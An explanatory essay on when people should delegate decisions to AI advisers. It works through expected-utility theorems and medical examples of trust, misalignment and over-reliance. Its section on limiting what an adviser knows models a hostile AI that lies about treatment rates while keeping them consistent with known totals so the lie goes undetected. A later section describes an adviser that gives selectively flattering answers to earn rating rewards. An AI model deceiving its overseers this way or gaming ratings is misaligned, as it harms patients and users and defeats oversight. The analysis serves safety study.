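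The simplest case is a system that shares the person's values. Write E for the system's expectation and E_π for hers. She totally trusts the system if

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. In other words, whenever she learns that the system expects something to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that total trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate every decision to the system.

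One direction of the proof is short. If total trust fails, there is some X and t for which she would expect X to be less than t even after learning that the system expects it to be at least t. Suppose the system is offered a bet that pays X − t. It accepts exactly when it expects X to be at least t, but given that it accepts, she expects to lose, so she should not delegate the bet.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with two states of the world, a and b, which the person thinks equally likely. One option pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other pays the reverse. If she chooses alone, her expected payoff is 0 from either option. The system has better evidence. When the true state is a, it assigns probability 0.8 to a, which gives the option that pays in a an expected payoff of 0.6 and the other −0.6. When the true state is b, it assigns probability 0.9 to b, which gives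 the option that pays in b an expected payoff of 0.8. The system picks the winning option in both states, so delegating yields 1.

Total trust does not require the system to be certain, but overconfidence can rule it out. For example, a system might identify the true state 80% of the time but always claim 95% confidence. On bets that win or lose 1, delegating to it gains 0.6 on average. But if a bet wins 1 when the system is right and loses 9 when it is wrong, the system accepts because its claimed confidence implies an average gain of 0.5, and the person actually loses 1 on average. Someone who knows that a language model is overconfident cannot totally trust it, though she may sensibly leave many decisions to it.

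### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues prove a similar result for systems whose values may differ from the person's. The person should be willing to delegate every decision to the system only if, on learning exactly what it believes and wants, she would agree with its ranking of the options. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the system must strictly prefer it too. The theorem assumes the system knows its own beliefs and values and may break ties either way. It also assumes that any two options can be combined into a third, which gives the result of one if some event happens and of the other otherwise.

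The condition is very demanding because options can be combined. If the person and the system disagree about one pair of options in one situation, someone can construct a decision between two options whose results differ only in that situation, where the system picks the one she likes less. Delegating that decision would make her worse off.

Even a tiny difference in values therefore rules out delegating every decision. Suppose a system counts a missed disease as 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, while the first patient counts it as 10 times as bad. The system's threshold for treatment is a probability of 0.1, while hers is 0.091, so at a probability of 0.095 it would decline a treatment she should take. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1, this mistake raises her expected loss only from 0.905 to 0.95. The theorem shows that the system would get some decision wrong, but not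 how often she will face such a decision or how much she would lose.

People can delegate a narrower range of decisions even when they disagree considerably with the system. In another example from the same paper, a person thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. The system will forecast a 0.6 or 0.4 chance of rain. She thinks these forecasts are far too close to 0.5, because she believes it always rains when the forecast is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4. By her beliefs, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone at any price, and better at prices between 0.4 and 0.6, where the system buys only when it will rain.

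She would do even better to use the forecast as evidence and decide for herself. At a price of 0.9 the system never buys, but she would buy whenever the forecast was 0.6 and gain 0.1 each time. Delegating can therefore be better than choosing without the advice but worse than choosing after hearing it.

### A misaligned adviser worth following

Without advice, the first patient should accept treatment, which has an expected loss of 0.8. Suppose an adviser can read a scan that she cannot, but counts a missed disease as only 3 times as bad as a needless treatment. Its threshold is therefore 0.25.

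| Scan | Share of patients | Probability of disease | Adviser recommends | Best choice for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.02 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Doubtful | 20% | 0.14 | Hold back | Treat |
| Suspicious | 20% | 0.8 | Treat | Treat |

The adviser gives her the wrong recommendation whenever the scan is doubtful. If she always follows it, her expected loss is 0.44, made up of 0.12 from clear scans, 0.28 from doubtful ones and 0.04 from suspicious ones. An adviser who shared her preferences would reduce the loss to 0.33. The scan lowers her expected loss by more than the difference in preferences raises it, so she should follow the adviser if she has no better one.

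A less informative scan reverses this conclusion. Suppose 40% of scans are clear, with a probability of 0.02, another 40% are doubtful, with 0.2, and the remaining 20% are suspicious, with 0.56. The adviser makes the same three recommendations, but following them now gives her an expected loss of 0.97, worse than ignoring the adviser. A recommendation to hold back lowers her probability only to 0.11, so she should take the treatment whatever the adviser recommends. If the adviser also reported its probabilities, she could apply her own threshold and reduce her expected loss to 0.49.

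Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which misalignment narrowly outweighs better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Choosing alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Before choosing, Bob can rule out one amount that is not in the box. If he shared her values, delegating to him would be worth 2.33 to her. But he values opening the box at either 4 more than she does or 3 less, with equal probability, which reduces the value of delegating to 1.92, so Alice should choose for herself.

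### Reach

A system can also be worth delegating to because it can do things a person cannot. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice faces one of three boxes at random while Bob faces one of five. His two extra boxes never contain a loss. Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.9, so she should delegate to him even if he charges her 1.2. She should delegate even to a hostile Bob if his worst option is better for her than her best.

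A system's greater reach can also make delegation worse. The system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or it may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have faced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives suggests that this danger is greatest when the system's values omit something its user cares about, because a system with more reach can sacrifice more of what was left out.

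A person who must decide in advance whether to rely on a system for a whole class of problems can compare the average payoff of her own choices on the problems she would face with the average payoff of the system's choices on the problems it would face. Herrmann and colleagues' scoring rule differs slightly because it also penalises missed gains, so a person using it could reject a system that has the higher average payoff but passes up more good gambles.

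If the decisions are small and frequent, a person can sometimes delegate and sometimes choose for herself, then shift toward whichever works better. In Herrmann and colleagues' preliminary simulations, this method settled on the better policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and a patient deciding about surgery may have only one try.

### The assumption of expected utility

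The delegation theorems assume that both the person and the system maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or depend on the context. They defend the assumption partly as a standard for how people should delegate. They also argue that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment when both parties are rational and easy to understand, it can only be harder with an opaque system.

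This argument supports the warning against universal delegation better than it supports delegating particular tasks. A system whose choices depend on how cases are worded may do well in a hospital's tests but badly with its patients. However, a hospital can compare average payoffs using only a record of the system's choices, without a utility function that explains them. It can therefore evaluate even an incoherent system if the test cases and their wording resemble those in actual use.

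### Limiting what an adviser knows

The robot in the off-switch game tries to give people what they want. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI that may be trying to do the opposite. In their model, a hospital knows what share of its patients need a treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who does not loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. The hospital therefore treats any group in which at least half need treatment.

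The hospital chooses which patient attributes to reveal, and the AI reports how common the need for treatment is among patients with each attribute. An aligned AI reports the true rates, while a misaligned one lies to do as much harm as it can. The false rates must still agree with the known total, or the hospital would catch the lie.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that, unknown to the hospital, exactly those patients have. An aligned AI says so, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that none of this 40% need treatment and that two thirds of the other 60% do. The total is still 40%, so the hospital cannot detect the lie. The hospital then treats the wrong 60% and loses 0.6 per patient.

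If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hospital can limit the damage by revealing only a rare attribute. Suppose 25% need treatment and 1% have the attribute. The AI can persuade the hospital to treat that 1%, but not the other 99%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. More generally, an attribute that picks out a share q of patients, up to the share who need treatment, can gain q at best and lose q at worst. If α is the probability that the AI is misaligned, revealing the attribute is worth

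(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q.

The hospital should therefore make q as large as the share who need treatment if α is below one half, and reveal nothing if α is above one half.

When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a misaligned AI may be able to choose which group to lie about, as it did in the 40% example. The hospital then has a reason to compromise.

| What the hospital reveals, if 40% need treatment | Best case | Worst case | Best policy if α is |
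|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| An attribute that 40% have | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

The hospital can do better if it knows something about how much an attribute could reveal. Fudenberg and Liang show that, when at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital is moderately suspicious, the best attributes can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient does not. If 30% need treatment, revealing such an attribute is worthwhile until α reaches about 0.71. The AI's lies do less harm here because any group it singles out must include some patients who benefit.

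These cut-offs depend on the hospital's losses. If the losses are 1 and 10, as for the first patient, and 20% of patients are sick, a hospital that reveals nothing treats everyone and has an expected loss of 0.8 per patient. If it reveals an attribute that could separate the sick from the healthy, an aligned AI can reduce the loss to 0, but a misaligned one can raise it to 2.8 by having the hospital treat all the healthy patients and none of the sick. The hospital should reveal the attribute only if α is below 0.8/2.8, or about 29%.

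The model covers only AI that is fully aligned or completely hostile. An adviser that counts a missed disease as 3 times as bad instead of 10 times is neither, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. Their best and worst cases also assume that the attributes turn out to be as useful as possible to whichever kind of AI the hospital has, so a typical AI would do less good or less harm than in those cases.

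### Advice that ends the search

Truthful advice can make a decision worse by changing what a person goes on to find out. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) describe someone writing an email in one of two styles, each equally likely to be right. The right style is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. Careful thought always reveals the right style but subtracts 4 from the payoff, leaving the writer with 1. Consulting an AI that is right 90% of the time subtracts 1, so relying on it is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. The writer is better off with the AI, but one email in ten is now in the wrong style.

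*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies when this happens to people who use advice perfectly rationally. The paper defines decision quality as the average payoff of the final action, before subtracting the cost of gathering information. In its main example, a treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients with a severe condition, 1 to the 30% at low risk, and −3 to the 60% for whom it is unsafe. Without advice, the doctor investigates each patient before deciding. With advice, the doctor first learns whether the patient has the severe condition.

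| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The doctor treats every patient who has the severe condition. Treatment would harm two thirds of the other patients, and identifying the third who would benefit slightly is not worth the effort. The doctor therefore stops investigating, so low-risk patients who would have received the treatment now go without it.

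Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower decision quality when there are only two possible states, such as sick and healthy. Advice can then only make disease seem more or less likely, whereas with three states it can also draw attention away from a useful distinction. The proof assumes that a person can choose any investigation, and that its cost equals the average amount by which it reduces some measure of uncertainty.

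A single test that adds a fixed loss does not fit that assumption, and advice can then do harm even with only two states. For example, suppose the first patient can take the test that is right 90% of the time and adds 0.2 to her loss. Without advice she takes it, and her expected loss is 0.48, of which 0.28 comes from errors. Now suppose an AI first tells her that her probability of disease is 0.03 or 0.37, each half of the time. The test is not worth taking in either case, so she declines treatment at 0.03 and accepts it at 0.37. Her expected loss from errors rises to 0.465, but her total expected loss falls slightly because she avoids the test.

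Whether lower decision quality matters depends on who saves the effort. This patient avoids a test she would have had to endure herself, so she gains overall. If the doctor saves the time and the patient suffers the errors, the same advice harms her. Chen and colleagues show that making advice more informative can lower decision quality before raising it. They recommend that organisations record how advice changes follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records, as well as final decisions.

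### Advice rewarded for seeming helpful

Immorlica and colleagues also give an example of an adviser that always tells the truth but is worth nothing. A user can buy product A, which is worth 0, or product B, which has two features that are each good or bad with equal probability. B is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B has an expected value of −0.25, so the user buys A. The adviser knows both features but can mention only one.

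The adviser's reward is how much its message would improve the user's choice if the user took the message at face value. Saying that one feature is good raises the expected value of B to 0.5, so the reward is 0.5. Saying that a feature is bad brings no reward, because the user would buy A anyway. The adviser therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one.

A user who understands this learns only that the features are not both bad. Three equally likely cases remain, and B is worth 2 in one of them and −1 in the other two, for an average of 0, so the advice is worth nothing to her. A user who takes the advice at face value expects to gain 0.5 from buying B, but also gets 0 on average.

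Changing the adviser's reward would fix the problem without giving it any new facts. If it mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, a message about a good feature would mean that both were good, and the advice would be worth 0.5, the same as knowing both features. Immorlica and colleagues suggest judging advice after the user has acted on it. Developers who train language models on people's immediate ratings risk rewarding answers that seem good at first but don't help people once they act on them.

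Users who know that a system has its own preferences may exaggerate theirs to compensate. Exaggerating is tempting with language models, which often adopt stated costs only partly. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, an AI avoids humour in emails, so a user with a mild preference for a funny email asks for a very funny one. That works if the only choices are funny and professional. But if the AI could also write a professional email with some humour, which the user would like best, the exaggerated request stops her from getting it.

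### How people use advice

Real users sometimes draw the wrong conclusions from advice, and they can rely on it too little as well as too much. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but made less effort when the AI was confident. People may therefore distrust a system and still let it replace their own investigation. In the insurance experiment, a ranking seemed to influence people more than the facts behind it did, yet most kept their old plans.

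Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor reads a scan that halves the first patient's odds of disease. The patient's probability of disease falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so she should still take the treatment. An AI then reads the same scan and reaches the same conclusion. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation and halves the odds again, the probability falls to 0.06 and the doctor wrongly advises against treatment. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists made this kind of mistake while also giving an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

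Health care may also encourage people to rely on AI too much. The Society for Risk Analysis press release *New Research Identifies “Agentic Loafing”* (2026) describes a study of clinicians who stop using AI as a tool and just approve its decisions. According to the study, the causes are pressure to perform, organisations that let people pass on responsibility without consequences, and the authority that numbers give a recommendation. It argues that the most dangerous systems are just reliable enough to weaken human judgement without ever raising an alarm.

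This is weak evidence of how clinicians behave. The researchers analysed 11 podcast episodes featuring the views of administrators, clinicians, regulators and AI researchers, then compared the themes with those in eight white papers from organisations such as the OECD and McKinsey. The two sets of sources agreed on 80% to 90% of the themes. That suggests the concern is common among people who write and talk about health care, but the study didn't measure how often clinicians approve bad advice. The researchers also offer a tool that scores a clinical unit's risk from 0 to 5, but hospitals would need to compare its scores with real decisions before relying on it.

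A clinician is sometimes right to approve advice without checking it. If an adviser makes an error in 2% of cases, and each error causes the patient a loss of 10, a check that catches every error prevents an average loss of 0.2 per case. The clinician is right to skip the check if the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of 0.3. If the effort is equivalent to only 0.1, the clinician should check, but may not if the patient bears nearly all of the loss from errors. A hospital could test whether its clinicians check enough by inserting some cases with deliberately wrong advice into a training exercise and counting how many they catch.
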